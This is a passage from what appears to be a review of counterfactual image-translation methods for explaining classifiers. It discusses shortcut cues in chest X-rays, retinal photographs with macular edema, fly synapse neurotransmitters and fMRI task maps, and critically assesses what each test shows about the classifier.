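| Method | Cardiomegaly | Pleural effusion | Edema |
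|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and colleagues' full method | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Same method without the classifier loss | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| CycleGAN | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

In the second row, removing the classifier loss brought their method down to about the level of CycleGAN, so that loss, rather than the network design, accounts for most of the difference between the two methods.

The gap between the first and last rows is harder to interpret. A shift of 0.8 is a much stricter requirement than a changed prediction. An image that goes from 0.1 to 0.7 changes the prediction but doesn't meet the 0.8 requirement. Singla and colleagues trained their generator to reach the extremes, while CycleGAN had no such target. They also trained their CycleGANs on 4,000 images per finding, compared with at least 25,000 for their own method. But CycleGAN's images were more realistic by their measure.

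Their CycleGAN also depended partly on f, because they trained it on 2,000 images for which f's output was above 0.9 and 2,000 for which it was below 0.1. Even so, only about half of the translations moved f's output far enough. Selecting the training images by f's output evidently doesn't ensure that the generator changes what f relies on.

The full method flips predictions very reliably, but that doesn't show why they flip. Singla and colleagues tried to find out using the cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest, which doctors use to diagnose an enlarged heart. When the generator turned positive images into negative ones, the ratio fell by 0.14 on average. They argue that if such a clinical measure changes along with the decision, f must be using clinically relevant information.

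The fall in the ratio doesn't show that f uses the size of the heart. Suppose f recognised cardiomegaly only by an incidental feature that is more common in patients with large hearts. The images f classified as positive would still show larger hearts on average than those it classified as negative. A discriminator trained on f's outputs could learn this difference, and the generator would then shrink the heart as well as remove the incidental feature. The ratio would fall as reported, even though f ignored heart size. To show that f uses heart size, one would have to change the size alone.

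Singla and colleagues did run a test of this kind on pacemakers. Their generator often removed pacemakers, and even with a special loss to preserve such objects, a detector found the pacemaker in only 52% of the altered images. A viewer might conclude that its disappearance had changed the diagnosis. To check, they took 300 patients with a pacemaker and a positive prediction for cardiomegaly, erased only the pacemaker and filled the gap from its surroundings. On average, f's output changed by just 0.03. The generator had therefore made a visible change that had almost no effect on the decision, even though it was trained with a classifier loss.

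They conclude that pacemakers do not influence the classifier's decisions about cardiomegaly. Their results support this well for the images they tested, at least on average. But these patients may also have had enlarged hearts, and if either cue is enough for a positive prediction, erasing the pacemaker leaves the prediction unchanged. Adding a pacemaker to images with a negative prediction would test whether the pacemaker alone is enough.

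### What the safeguards can establish

A classifier loss doesn't solve the problem in the two-cue example, because it doesn't penalise changes that f ignores. Once the generator has changed both cues, GANterfactual's classifier loss has the same small value, about 0.004, for all three classifiers. The three training runs can therefore produce identical images even though the classifiers rely on different cues.

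Researchers can detect the remaining problem by deliberately replacing the classifier. They could train one classifier on images in which only the lungs predict the label and another on images in which only the marker does, then explain both with the same method on the original images, where the two cues occur together. A faithful method should point to the lungs for the first classifier and to the marker for the second. A plain CycleGAN fails by design because it doesn't use the classifier. DAC could pass because it runs each classifier on the hybrid images and the marker is in a corner, away from the lungs. A generator trained with a classifier loss might pass or fail, depending on how strongly its discriminators penalize images in which only one cue changes.

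Shih and colleagues tested GANMEX by randomising the classifier's weights. This test is easier to pass than a comparison of two trained classifiers known to rely on different features. If the explanations change when the weights are randomised, the classifier has some influence on them, but part of what they show may still come from the dataset. Comparing two trained classifiers is also closer to how people use these explanations.

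Balanced datasets address the cause of the problem. If both marker styles are equally common among healthy and pneumonia images, the discriminator no longer pushes the generator to change the marker. The translation should then alter only the lungs, and the three classifiers in the example would give 0.95, 0.05 and 0.50, as in the last column of the table. The translation would fail to flip the second classifier, which shows that this classifier relies on something other than the lungs. Balancing the translation network's training images is therefore useful even if f was trained on unbalanced ones. But one can balance only the features one knows about, and only if some images break the pattern, which none did in DeGrave and colleagues' first dataset.

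### Tests with planted shortcuts

In real data, no one knows for certain what a classifier relies on, so it is hard to tell whether an explanation is right. Some researchers therefore plant a shortcut in the training images and check whether an explanation method finds it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans (2026)* gives an example with photographs of smiling and serious people. A "true" counterfactual changes the mouth, while a "false" one leaves the mouth alone and makes a watermark more visible, which suggests that the classifier uses the watermark. The terms are confusing because a "false" counterfactual can accurately show what a flawed classifier relies on.

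In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) compared four methods on several planted shortcuts. One was a copyright tag on photographs of smiling people. Another was the hospital that microscope images of tissue came from, with all malignant samples from one hospital and all benign samples from another. All four methods use a diffusion model to keep the images realistic, and one, SCE, is the team's own.

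The table gives the results for the tissue images. The second column shows how many of the successful flips also changed the prediction of a second network trained to imitate the classifier, a test for adversarial patterns. The third compares how often the counterfactuals changed the classifier's dominant feature with how often that feature really dominated. For the last column, a simulated user who knew the correct answers used the counterfactuals to correct the training data. The column shows the share of the classifier's errors that disappeared after retraining.

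| Method | Flip rate | Flips shared by the imitation | Dominant feature score | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 93.0% | 44.6% | 2.1% | −3.8% |
| FastDiME | 77.5% | 60.0% | 64.5% | 16.3% |
| ACE | 56.5% | 29.2% | 12.8% | 7.0% |
| SCE | 53.0% | 100.0% | 64.8% | 22.0% |

DiME had the highest flip rate but was the least useful method, because it almost never changed the feature that mattered most and retraining with its counterfactuals made the classifier slightly worse. SCE had the lowest flip rate and the best result on every other measure.

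These methods, however, fail differently from a translation network. DiME tends to find a minor change that flips the prediction, while a CycleGAN tends to change everything that differs between the classes. A CycleGAN could therefore do well on the dominant feature score because the dominant feature is among its many changes. Bender and colleagues' sparsity score would be more likely to reveal this. It is 1 minus the ratio of the average change in all other features to the largest change. In the two-cue example, changing both cues equally gives a sparsity of 0, and changing only one gives 1. A counterfactual that changes a single cue and still flips the prediction is good evidence that f relies on that cue.

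*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that fails more like a translation network. A diffusion autoencoder encodes a photograph as a list of numbers, shifts the list in a single direction that changes the classifier's output, and generates a new photograph. The method was applied to a blond-hair classifier trained on photographs in which hair colour and gender agreed 98% of the time. The edits were realistic and did affect the classifier, but they tended to change hair colour and gender together, so they didn't separate the shortcut from the real feature. By the same kind of imitation test, 95% of the flips were not adversarial, yet retraining with the edited images removed only 5% of the errors on average, with large differences between runs.

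The 2026 paper also acknowledges that SCE can isolate features only if they occupy different regions, so it fails when one of them is global. Its new method, DiDAE, changes one component of an image's code at a time, which can separate features that overlap in the image. It counts a flip as verified only if the real classifier changes its prediction on the generated image and a second encoding confirms that the intended component changed.

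In one test, DiDAE examined a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars on railways. It found 40 verified flips for a component labelled "tracks". The pairs of images showed that this component represented a central view down a receding track, which the label alone would not have revealed. After one round of retraining against this shortcut, average accuracy across groups with and without the feature rose from 96.4% to 97.2%. Verifying flips is better than only counting them, but the verification doesn't check that the other components stayed the same. If changing the track also darkens the whole photograph, either change could have caused the flip.

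Neither benchmark includes a CycleGAN or a StarGAN. Testing one on the same planted shortcuts would be fairly easy and would show how often a translation network's visible changes include features that the classifier ignores.

### When the class difference is the goal

A good reply to all of this is that some users don't need an explanation of a classifier. In *Counterfactual Explanation and Instance-Generation using Cycle-Consistent Generative Adversarial Networks*, Zia, Nisar and Murtaza (2023) deliberately leave the classifier out, arguing that a diagnosis requires more evidence than a classifier needs for its decision. They compare their method to a radiologist who has seen many scans and judges a new one against a mental picture of how the same patient would look when healthy.

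A biologist may want to know how two kinds of cell differ. If the cells differ in five ways and a classifier uses only one, a faithful explanation of the classifier would leave out the other four. The generator tends to change everything that differs between the two kinds, which is an advantage for this purpose.

The dataset still has to be suitable. Zia and colleagues assume that a diseased image and its healthy counterpart differ only in features specific to the class. If the two sets come from different scanners, the difference map will include differences between the scanners, even though no classifier is involved. The biologist also does not need to know what f relies on, but has to ask whether each visible difference comes from the cells or from how they were prepared and photographed. New images from another laboratory, or direct measurements of the feature in the original images,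 can help to answer that.

The same translations can help check a dataset before anyone trains a classifier on it. If a CycleGAN keeps changing the markers in the corners of X-rays, a classifier could learn to use them too, so the hospital can crop them out or collect better images first.

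## Retinal photographs and the signs of macular edema

Narayanaswamy and colleagues wanted both to explain a classifier and to learn something new about a disease. Their classifier detects diabetic macular edema, a swelling at the centre of the retina and a leading cause of preventable blindness. It works from ordinary retinal photographs and does so more accurately than specialists can. They used a CycleGAN to find out which property of the photographs makes this possible.

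### The same photographs with two sets of labels

The macula is the central part of the retina, and the fovea, a small pit in its middle, provides the sharpest vision. In macular edema, fluid thickens the macula. Doctors measure the thickness with optical coherence tomography (OCT), which produces a three-dimensional scan. Because OCT is expensive, screening programmes usually rely on a fundus photograph, a flat colour picture of the back of the eye. Graders check these photographs for hard exudates, yellow deposits of fat that often accompany the swelling.

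Exudates are a poor substitute for measuring retinal thickness. Varadarajan, Bavishi and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema grades from fundus photographs*, cite one study in which only 42% of patients with exudates had edema on the scan, and another in which a third of the eyes with edema showed no such signs in the photograph. They therefore trained a network on photographs labelled from scans. They used 7,072 photographs from a hospital's retina clinic in Bangkok, each with an OCT scan of the same eye. Two doctors measured retinal thickness at the centre of the fovea on the scans, and an eye counted as having edema if the thickness was at least 250 micrometres.

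The network was developed on 6,039 photographs and tested on 1,033. It detected edema in 85% of the test eyes that had it and correctly identified 80% of the eyes without it. Three retinal specialists who graded the same photographs detected 82% to 85% of the eyes with edema, but correctly identified only 45% to 50% of those without it.

Narayanaswamy's team, which shared several members with Varadarajan's, started from a related comparison between two networks with the same architecture, trained on the same photographs. The network trained on labels from the scans reached an AUC of 0.85, while the one trained on labels from experts who had read the photographs reached 0.74.

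When every eye with edema is paired with every healthy eye, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the eye with edema scores higher. For example, if two eyes with edema score 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy eyes score 0.6 and 0.1, the eye with edema scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

Since only the labels differed, the photographs had to contain some sign of edema that the experts' labels missed.

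### Cropping and heatmaps

The team first tried to find where in the photograph this sign is. Experts marked the fovea and the optic disc, the bright oval where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The team then blanked out everything outside a circle around one of these landmarks and trained a new network on the result, repeating this for 16 combinations of landmark and circle size.

In Varadarajan and colleagues' version of this experiment, a circle around the fovea with a radius of a quarter of the optic disc's diameter was enough for an AUC of 0.75. With a radius of one disc diameter, the AUC was above 0.85, about as good as with the whole photograph. Around the optic disc, the radius had to reach 2.5 disc diameters before the AUC passed 0.8. They conclude that their model mainly uses the area around the fovea. This is likely, but they used a separate network for each circle, so the experiment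 shows which areas contain the information, but not which ones the original network uses.

The second step applied Grad-CAM to the trained networks. On three sample photographs with edema, the heatmaps for the network trained on scan labels centred on the fovea, while those for the network trained on the experts' labels centred on the exudates. Three examples are not many, but they agree with the cropping experiment. They don't show which features of the fovea matter.

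### Amplifying the change by repeated translation

For the third step, the team trained a CycleGAN on photographs of eyes with and without edema. One generator adds edema and the other removes it. The team kept the classifier f out of the training so that the generators could not learn to encode the class in hidden patterns.

The changes were hard to see after one translation, so in the fourth step the team fed each output back into the same generator, up to four times in total. They ran f on 200 photographs, about half of them with edema, and on the translated versions.

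| Number of translations | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.804 | 0.746–0.862 |
| 1 | 0.374 | 0.294–0.450 |
| 2 | 0.180 | 0.139–0.241 |
| 3 | 0.130 | 0.087–0.186 |
| 4 | 0.106 | 0.060–0.156 |

An AUC below 0.5 here means that the translation worked, because the team kept each photograph's original label. Normally it would mean that the classifier is worse than guessing. In the example with four eyes, a perfect exchange would give the eyes that started with edema scores of 0.6 and 0.1, and the eyes that started healthy 0.9 and 0.4. The eye that started with edema would score higher in only one of the four pairs, so the AUC would be 0.25, which is 1 minus the original 0.75.

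The first translation gets only part of the way from 0.804 to its mirror image, 0.196, and the second roughly reaches it. The third and fourth go past it, so f separates the translated images more cleanly than it separates real photographs. These later images exaggerate the signs of edema or of health beyond what a typical eye shows. That makes them useful for spotting a faint change, but they no longer show the smallest change that would alter the prediction.

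Narayanaswamy and colleagues list two adversarial losses and a cycle loss in their training objective, but no identity loss, which would penalise a generator for altering an image that already belongs to the target class. This is probably why repetition works, since the generator that adds edema can add more to an eye that already appears to have it. If each pass brightened a spot by 2 steps on a 256-step scale, four passes would brighten it by 8. Repetition would also amplify a slight tint or other by-product of the generator, so a change that becomes visible this way isn't necessarily a sign of disease.

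As expected, the generators added exudates when translating towards edema and removed them in the other direction. They also made the area around the fovea brighter when translating towards edema and darker in the other direction. This second change was so subtle that Narayanaswamy and colleagues recommend viewing the series as an animation. They selected the examples in the main paper, but the supplement includes five randomly chosen photographs for each direction, in which they describe the same two changes.

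### Predicting edema from average colours

In the fifth step, the team went back to real photographs to check whether the brightness of the fovea is related to edema. They drew ten concentric circles around the fovea and averaged the red, green and blue values inside each one, which reduced each photograph to 30 numbers. They trained two simple classifiers on these numbers: a linear support vector machine (SVM), which adds up weighted features, and a neural network with one hidden layer. They also tried a single yes-or-no feature for the presence of exudates, and both kinds of feature together. The table gives the AUC in percent.

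| Features | Linear SVM | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Average colours | 72.4 | 76.3 |
| Presence of exudates | 74.1 | 74.1 |
| Both | 81.4 | 82.2 |

The full network f, using the pixels, reached 84.7. Average colours are a crude description of a photograph, yet they predict the scan result about as well as exudates do, and combining the two works considerably better than using either alone. This makes it unlikely that the brightening was merely a by-product of the generator.

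Narayanaswamy and colleagues say that the combined features come very close to explaining all of f's performance. Adding the colours closes about three quarters of the gap between exudates alone and f. But the team also trained a version of the network to predict other patient information at the same time. This version reached 89, and adding the colours closes only a little more than half of the gap between exudates alone and this version.

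It is also unclear what the colour averages measure. Exudates are yellow, so a circle that contains many of them has a different average colour. The exudate feature records only whether any are present, so the colours might add information about their number and their distance from the fovea. The size of the circles matters because larger circles take in more exudates. The paper gives a spacing of 5 mm, which can't be a distance on the retina, since the tenth circle would then have a radius of around 50 mm and a human eye is only about 24 mm across. Repeating the test on eyes without exudates could settle the question, because exudates could not be the reason if the colours still predicted edema in those eyes.

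### Whether the classifier uses the brightness of the fovea

Even a perfect match in AUC would show only that the simple features carry as much information as f extracts from the photograph, not that f extracts the same information. Suppose the swelling also blurred the small blood vessels near the fovea, and f relied entirely on this blur. Then f could still reach 84.7, and the simple classifiers would still reach 82.2, because their scores don't depend on f. The fifth step therefore identifies a class difference but doesn't show whether f relies on it.

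The falling AUC in the fourth step is good evidence that f relies on something the generators changed. But they changed the exudates and the brightness together, possibly along with other properties that nobody noticed. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) warn in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* that in CycleGAN-based methods the most striking change can hide others. Narayanaswamy and colleagues point out that a single translation seems to be enough to change f's classification, although the brightening is still too faint for people to see. This may be because f is very sensitive to brightness, or because it responded to the exudates.

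Exudates are unlikely to be the only sign that f uses. Its AUC is about ten points higher than their presence alone can provide, and its heatmaps centre on the fovea. The mistakes of Varadarajan's network also suggest that its output varies with thickness. Of the healthy eyes that it wrongly classified as having edema, 28% were thicker than 225 micrometres, which is just below the threshold, compared with 20% for the specialists. Of the eyes with edema that it missed, 35% were thinner than 275 micrometres, compared with 17% for the specialists. A network that uses a property that changes gradually with the swelling would be expected to make such borderline errors. That property could be foveal brightness or the imagined blur.

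Editing real photographs would be a more direct test, which the five steps don't include. Someone could brighten only the fovea in a photograph of a healthy eye, by as much as the generator does, and run f on the result. The same brightening elsewhere on the retina would be a control, much like the random patches that DeGrave and colleagues used for their X-ray markers. Erasing the exudates from a photograph of an eye with edema, without changing the fovea, would test the other cue. Both edits are fairly easy, because the brightening is smooth and confined to a small area, and exudates have visible outlines.

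### Later evidence on the foveal finding

Other researchers have confirmed that flat photographs contain information about retinal thickness. The American Academy of Ophthalmology summarises a study of 17,997 fundus photographs from two clinical trials. A network predicted whether the retina was thicker than 250 micrometres with an AUC of 0.97 or 0.91, depending on the measure of thickness. More recently, Ebrahimi, Dadzie and colleagues (2026) used near-infrared photographs for the same purpose in *Deep Learning Prediction of Retinal Thickness from Near-Infrared Fundus Photography*.

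It is less clear why a swollen fovea should look brighter. Narayanaswamy and colleagues suggest that the swelling changes the shape of the foveal pit, so that it reflects light differently. They add that this needs more extensive validation with paired photographs and scans. One could start by checking whether brightness rises with measured thickness in their own 7,072 pairs. *Quantitative Color Fundus Autofluorescence in Patients with Diabetes Mellitus* measured the faint light that the retina itself emits under blue illumination, and found that it was stronger in patients with macular edema. In patients with diabetes, its intensity also rose with the thickness of the fovea. But the researchers suspect a build-up of fluorescent substances, a mechanism unrelated to reflection from the pit.

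Later counterfactual studies of the retina don't settle the matter either. *Explaining in Style* (2021) used a StyleGAN to explain a macular edema classifier trained on a different dataset, and found mainly known signs of disease. *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues, 2023) explains fundus classifiers for a different condition, diabetic retinopathy.

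Liu, Ali and colleagues (2022), again largely from Google, return to the foveal finding in *Deep learning to detect optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema*. They trained a new system on almost 1.2 million pairs of photographs and scans. It correctly detected edema in some eyes without any exudates near the fovea, so the new system, at least, doesn't depend on exudates alone. In a random selection of its errors, they found some photographs with poor contrast or a shadow over the macula, which they consider consistent with the earlier result about brightness. It is, but a shadow would also hinder a classifier that relied on any other detail in the macula.

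Their comparison with Varadarajan's original network may be more informative. The table shows the AUC of both systems for edema at the centre of the macula.

| Test images | Camera | Original network | New system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | Kowa | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| United Kingdom | Topcon | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| India | Crystalvue or Topcon | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Australia | Topcon | 0.73 | 0.86 |

The original network did well in Thailand, where the test photographs came from the same hospital and camera model as its training images, but much worse elsewhere. A network that relied on a slight difference in brightness might well behave like this, since cameras differ in exposure and colour. Narayanaswamy and colleagues remark that such a cue requires rather precise calibration. But the patients and the thickness thresholds also differed between countries, so the drop can't be attributed to the cameras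 alone.

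## Fly synapses and the neurotransmitters they release

Narayanaswamy's team could start from yellow exudates, which doctors already knew were a sign of edema. Biologists who look at fruit-fly synapses through an electron microscope have no such starting point. A nerve cell sends a signal across a synapse by releasing a chemical, the neurotransmitter, which it stores in tiny sacs called vesicles. In larger animals, experts can tell synapses that excite the next cell from those that inhibit it by the shape of the vesicles or the symmetry of the synapse. In insects, a neural network can tell which transmitter a synapse releases, but experts can't do so reliably.

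Researchers have mapped the wiring of whole fly brains from electron microscope images. The maps show which cells connect, but not whether the connections excite or inhibit. Acetylcholine excites the next cell, GABA inhibits it, and glutamate can do either in a fly. Identifying a cell type's transmitter in the laboratory can take weeks, and biologists knew it for only about 700 of the roughly 7,000 types in the central brain.

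### An accurate network and its possible shortcuts

In *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster* (2024), the four developers of DAC and 19 co-authors trained a network to predict which of six transmitters a synapse releases. Its input is a cube of image data, 640 nanometres on each side, centred on where the cell releases its transmitter. Because no one had labelled individual synapses, the team took types of neuron whose transmitter earlier laboratory studies had identified, found neurons of those types in the brain map, and gave all of a neuron's synapses the same label.

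The team tested the network on 40,104 synapses from 185 neurons held out of the training set. Accuracy averaged 87% across the six transmitters, compared with 17% for guessing. A majority vote among each neuron's synapses raised the average to 94%. For a second fly's brain, imaged at half the resolution, accuracy was 78% for synapses and 91% for neurons.

The team wanted to check that the network wasn't relying on features unrelated to the transmitter, a well-founded concern given the labelled data.

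| Transmitter | Labelled synapses | Neurons they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Acetylcholine | 153,593 | 587 |
| GABA | 32,836 | 175 |
| Dopamine | 9,526 | 83 |
| Glutamate | 7,953 | 50 |
| Serotonin | 4,732 | 5 |
| Octopamine | 2,924 | 6 |

All the serotonin synapses come from five neurons. A classifier could therefore recognize this class by anything else the five have in common, such as their position in the brain or the darkness of the surrounding tissue.

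The team checked two possible confounders, brain region and hemilineage (a group of neurons with a shared developmental origin). In separate tests, they trained the network on synapses from some regions or hemilineages and tested it on synapses from others. Accuracy stayed high both times, so the network probably doesn't depend much on either. But the hemilineage test set contained no serotonin or octopamine neurons, the two types with the fewest neurons.

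The optic lobes, which process vision, provide a further check because the training set contained few of their neurons. The network correctly labelled 96% of about 29,000 acetylcholine neurons there, which would be hard to do by recognising locations. For glutamate neurons, it was right for 91% of about 1,600 neurons of two types, but for only 61% of about 5,700 of six other types, and it labelled most of the rest as GABA neurons.

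The network predicted dopamine for 99.9% of Kenyon cells in both brains, but these cells, which belong to a memory centre called the mushroom body, release acetylcholine. The team had left them out of the training data because their synapses look unusual. The error doesn't seem to come from a shortcut based on neighbouring dopamine synapses, although the image cube can include these as well as the synapse at its centre. Dopamine neurons form many synapses near Kenyon cells but are sparse around their dendrites, so such a shortcut should have caused fewer errors there. Instead, the network predicted dopamine for 95% of the dendrites and 77% of the axons.

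The team suggests two other explanations. Kenyon-cell synapses may have an uncommon biology that the network confuses with dopamine. Or they may have appeared in the background of training images labelled "dopamine", so that the network learned to treat them as a sign of dopamine. They would then play the same role as the word "portable" on an X-ray.

Ordinary heatmaps didn't help the team find out what the network uses, because the highlighted areas were too large and variable to interpret. The team suspects that they also highlight features unrelated to the class, such as the synapse's orientation, the tissue section's thickness and variations in brightness. A translated image should keep the orientation and most other irrelevant properties of the original, so comparing the two removes much of this distraction.

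### Finding features in translated pairs

The team trained its 15 CycleGANs on the classifier's training images from the first brain. To save computation, it used two-dimensional images instead of cubes and retrained the classifier on them. The explanations therefore apply to the retrained classifier, not directly to the network that reached 87%. The two may use different features, since a flat image has no depth information.

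The team applied DAC's threshold of 0.8 to both the original and the translated images. It then used DAC with DeepLift to find the smallest region that determines the classification in each image pair, and inspected the 40 image pairs with the smallest regions for each pair of transmitters.

This selection favours compact features, so a texture spread throughout the cell would rarely show up among the 40 pairs, even if the classifier used it.

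People then looked for visible differences inside the selected regions. They counted a difference only if it appeared in both directions of translation. For example, translating a GABA synapse into an acetylcholine synapse brightened the cleft, the narrow gap between the two cells, and the reverse translation darkened it.

This rule removes some by-products of the generators. If both generators slightly darkened every image, the cleft would become darker in both directions of translation, and the team would reject the change. But if the labelled GABA neurons happened to lie in more heavily stained tissue, the generators would darken images when translating to GABA and brighten them when translating to acetylcholine. This change would pass the rule, although staining has nothing to do with the transmitter. A change that reverses with the direction of translation is therefore good evidence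 that a feature differs between the two sets of training images, but not that the difference is biological.

The team found at least one feature for every pair of transmitters. The differences it tested on real images were all between the three fast-acting transmitters.

| Transmitters | Difference |
|---|---|
| Acetylcholine and GABA | acetylcholine has a brighter cleft |
| Acetylcholine and glutamate | acetylcholine has a brighter cleft, glutamate a darker T-bar |
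| GABA and glutamate | glutamate has larger vesicles |

A T-bar is a T-shaped structure at the place where vesicles release their contents. The team also lists differences in dense core vesicles, which have a dark centre, and in postsynaptic densities, the dark patches on the receiving side of a synapse.

Some of the differences are small. Vesicle diameter, for example, changed by less than one pixel, or under 4 nanometres, between GABA and glutamate. The team thinks this would have been nearly impossible to notice without paired images. Such pairs let a viewer compare a vesicle directly with its altered version, whereas vesicles in unrelated images differ in many other ways.

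### A blind measurement on real synapses

To check whether these differences exist outside the generated images, annotators outlined the clefts, T-bars and vesicles in 222 original images (75 of GABA synapses, 85 of acetylcholine and 62 of glutamate). The annotators didn't know which transmitter the network had predicted. This matters because the edge of a cleft can be hard to place, and someone who expected a bright cleft might draw the outline around the brighter pixels.

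The measurements supported all the differences in the table. Acetylcholine synapses had brighter clefts than both GABA and glutamate synapses (p ≤ 0.0001). Glutamate synapses had larger vesicles than GABA synapses and darker T-bars than acetylcholine synapses (p ≤ 0.001 for each). A p-value of 0.001 means that a difference at least this large would occur in about one in a thousand samples if the two groups did not really differ.

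The evidence for vesicle size is weaker than its p-value suggests. The annotators measured 1,382 GABA vesicles and 1,153 glutamate vesicles, but these came from only 75 and 62 synapses, or about 19 vesicles each. The test assumes that vesicles from the same synapse are independent once the transmitter is known, as the team acknowledges. If they resemble one another, with a correlation of ρ between their sizes, N vesicles provide only as much information as

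$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(19-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, the 1,153 glutamate vesicles would count as about 410. The difference may well survive this correction, but the p-value would be larger.

Glutamate synapses have both a darker cleft and a darker T-bar than acetylcholine synapses, which could mean that the glutamate images are simply darker overall. The small regions found by DAC are evidence against this, because an overall change in brightness would not be confined to the synapse. Measuring a nearby patch of ordinary tissue in the same 222 images would test this more directly. Repeating the measurements in the second fly's brain, which was prepared and stained differently, would show whether the differences are specific to one specimen.

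Even if all these features are real, they don't account for the network's accuracy. The team trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features, on three of them, using 80% of 219 synapses for training and the rest for testing. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the three fast-acting transmitters, was 0.52, compared with 0.33 for guessing. With only about 44 test synapses, the 0.52 could easily be off by 0.1, but the network did much better on the harder task of choosing between six transmitters.

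The team concludes that its list of features isn't exhaustive. That is probably true, but a classifier trained on about 175 synapses may also not make full use of the features it has. In the retinal study, by contrast, average colours and exudates together came within a few points of the full network.

### Which test concerns the classifier

The blind measurement, like the colour averages in the retinal study, doesn't involve the classifier's output, so it confirms that the classes differ but not that the classifier relies on that difference.

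Exchanging regions shows that the classifier relies on something inside them. Eckstein and colleagues describe this exchange as similar to an intervention, but warn that their method can at most identify a correlation between features and labels. These statements are compatible because the exchange shows what causes the classifier's output to change, but can't show that releasing acetylcholine causes a synapse to have a bright cleft.

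The viewers noticed the change in brightness, but the classifier may have responded to something less visible in the same place. A region around the cleft also contains the membranes on both sides and perhaps part of a T-bar, and copying the region back changes the brightness, outline and texture of all these structures together.

As with the fovea, a direct edit could close this gap. The team's annotations outline the clefts, so it would be fairly easy to brighten only the clefts of the GABA synapses, by the average difference in brightness from acetylcholine synapses, and check whether the classifier's score for acetylcholine rises. Changing the size of the vesicles without disturbing their surroundings would be harder.

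The network's mistakes provide some indirect evidence that it treats dense core vesicles, or something that accompanies them, as a sign of octopamine. Many neurons for which it predicts octopamine actually contain other substances stored in these vesicles. The team therefore advises users that an unexpected octopamine prediction may indicate only that the neuron has dense core vesicles.

It may also respond to dark objects in general. In a manual check of 4,306 automatically detected synapses, 32% were not synapses, but the share was 43% among those predicted to release octopamine. Serotonin predictions have a similar problem. About 20 large neurons known to release neuropeptides, a different kind of signalling molecule, received the label "serotonin", perhaps because some of the serotonin neurons in the training data also release neuropeptides.

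### QuAC on synthetic cells and synapses

With real synapses, no one has a complete list of the differences that an explanation should find. QuAC's developers therefore also created *Fictus aggregatum*, a set of artificial cell images whose classes represent different levels of protein aggregation (clumping). Because they had programmed the differences, they could check whether QuAC found them all. Funke Lab's *Example gallery* reports that QuAC's changes to the images were generally what the developers expected, although it sometimes produced them "in surprising ways".

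That is encouraging, but the surprises could be a problem in real research. Someone who knows that two classes differ in their protein clumps can recognise an odd-looking change as a version of that difference, but a biologist who doesn't know this might interpret the same change as something new.

The synthetic cells are also a better test of whether a method can find the differences between classes than of whether it can explain a classifier, because the developers programmed those differences but did not determine which ones the classifier would use.

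For the fly synapses, QuAC suggested "quite a few new features" that could distinguish the transmitters. According to Funke Lab, the developers were still investigating how common these features are. New features would be welcome, because the earlier list left much of the classifier's accuracy unexplained, but each one remains a hypothesis until someone measures it in real images.

The QuAC paper also discusses applying the method to images that the classifier gets wrong, which may reveal unexpected similarities between classes or differences within one. It would be interesting to try this on Kenyon cells, by translating a synapse from the predicted class, dopamine, to acetylcholine and seeing where the image has to change for the prediction to become correct. A change at the central synapse would suggest that the synapse's own appearance misled the classifier, rather than its surroundings,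 which a change near the edge would suggest. The result would need some caution, since a generator trained without Kenyon cells may not translate them well.

In the software's documentation, Funke Lab's *The classifier* warns that explanations will be "at most as good as the classifier that they explain", and that a bad classifier may lead to bad explanations. It recommends a classifier that is at least almost as good as a human. This advice makes sense for biologists studying synapses, who can learn little from an inaccurate classifier, but less sense for someone auditing a classifier for flaws.

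Adjavon, QuAC's first author, describes the aim of this research as improving our ability to do science, so the biological use comes first. For this purpose, the data matter as much as the classifier. According to the Funke Lab project page, the QuAC paper discusses how researchers should collect datasets that allow such methods to provide insight. The fly data suggest that fifty serotonin neurons with 100 synapses each would be more useful than five with 1,000 each, because all fifty are less likely to share some irrelevant property.

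### Using the predictions and testing the features

Other biologists have used the transmitter predictions. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* (2024) applies the image-based method to the fly's visual system, where laboratory work had already identified the transmitters of dozens of cell types. Comparing predictions with such results tests whether the network predicts the correct transmitter, but not whether it relies on cleft brightness or vesicle size to do so.

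The team expects its procedure to work on brain images from other species. Vertebrate synapses could provide a test of the features it finds, because experts already know that the vesicles of excitatory and inhibitory synapses look different in vertebrates. Showing viewers translated images of these synapses, without telling them what to look for, would test whether they rediscover a known difference in real tissue. Swapping or editing the vesicles in the images could then show whether the classifier relies on that difference.

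## Brain-activity maps and cell images

Matsui and colleagues trained a translation network on maps of brain activity to explain a classifier, then tested whether the network's changes to a map affect the classifier more than the average difference between two classes does. Translation networks for cell images are usually meant to show biologists how treated or diseased cells differ from healthy ones, and many involve no classifier.

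### A classifier of brain activity

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen to estimate which parts of the brain are active. The Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans, includes fMRI data from people performing seven tasks on emotion, gambling, language, movement, relational reasoning, social cognition and working memory. Most maps show the difference between two conditions, such as looking at faces and looking at shapes in the emotion task. Matsui and colleagues flattened the surface of the brain into a grey picture and shrank it to 50 by 140 pixels.

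Their classifier f was a VGG network pretrained to recognise objects in photographs. They retrained it on 4,730 maps and kept 518 for validation. It classified 478 of the validation maps by task correctly, or about 92%, compared with 14% for guessing.

The counterfactual activation generator, which translates the maps, is StarGAN with an added classifier loss. The classifier loss has a weight of 1, and the other losses keep their StarGAN weights, including 10 for reconstruction. For six of the tasks, the classifier f assigned the target task to all 518 translated maps, and for movement it did so for 512.

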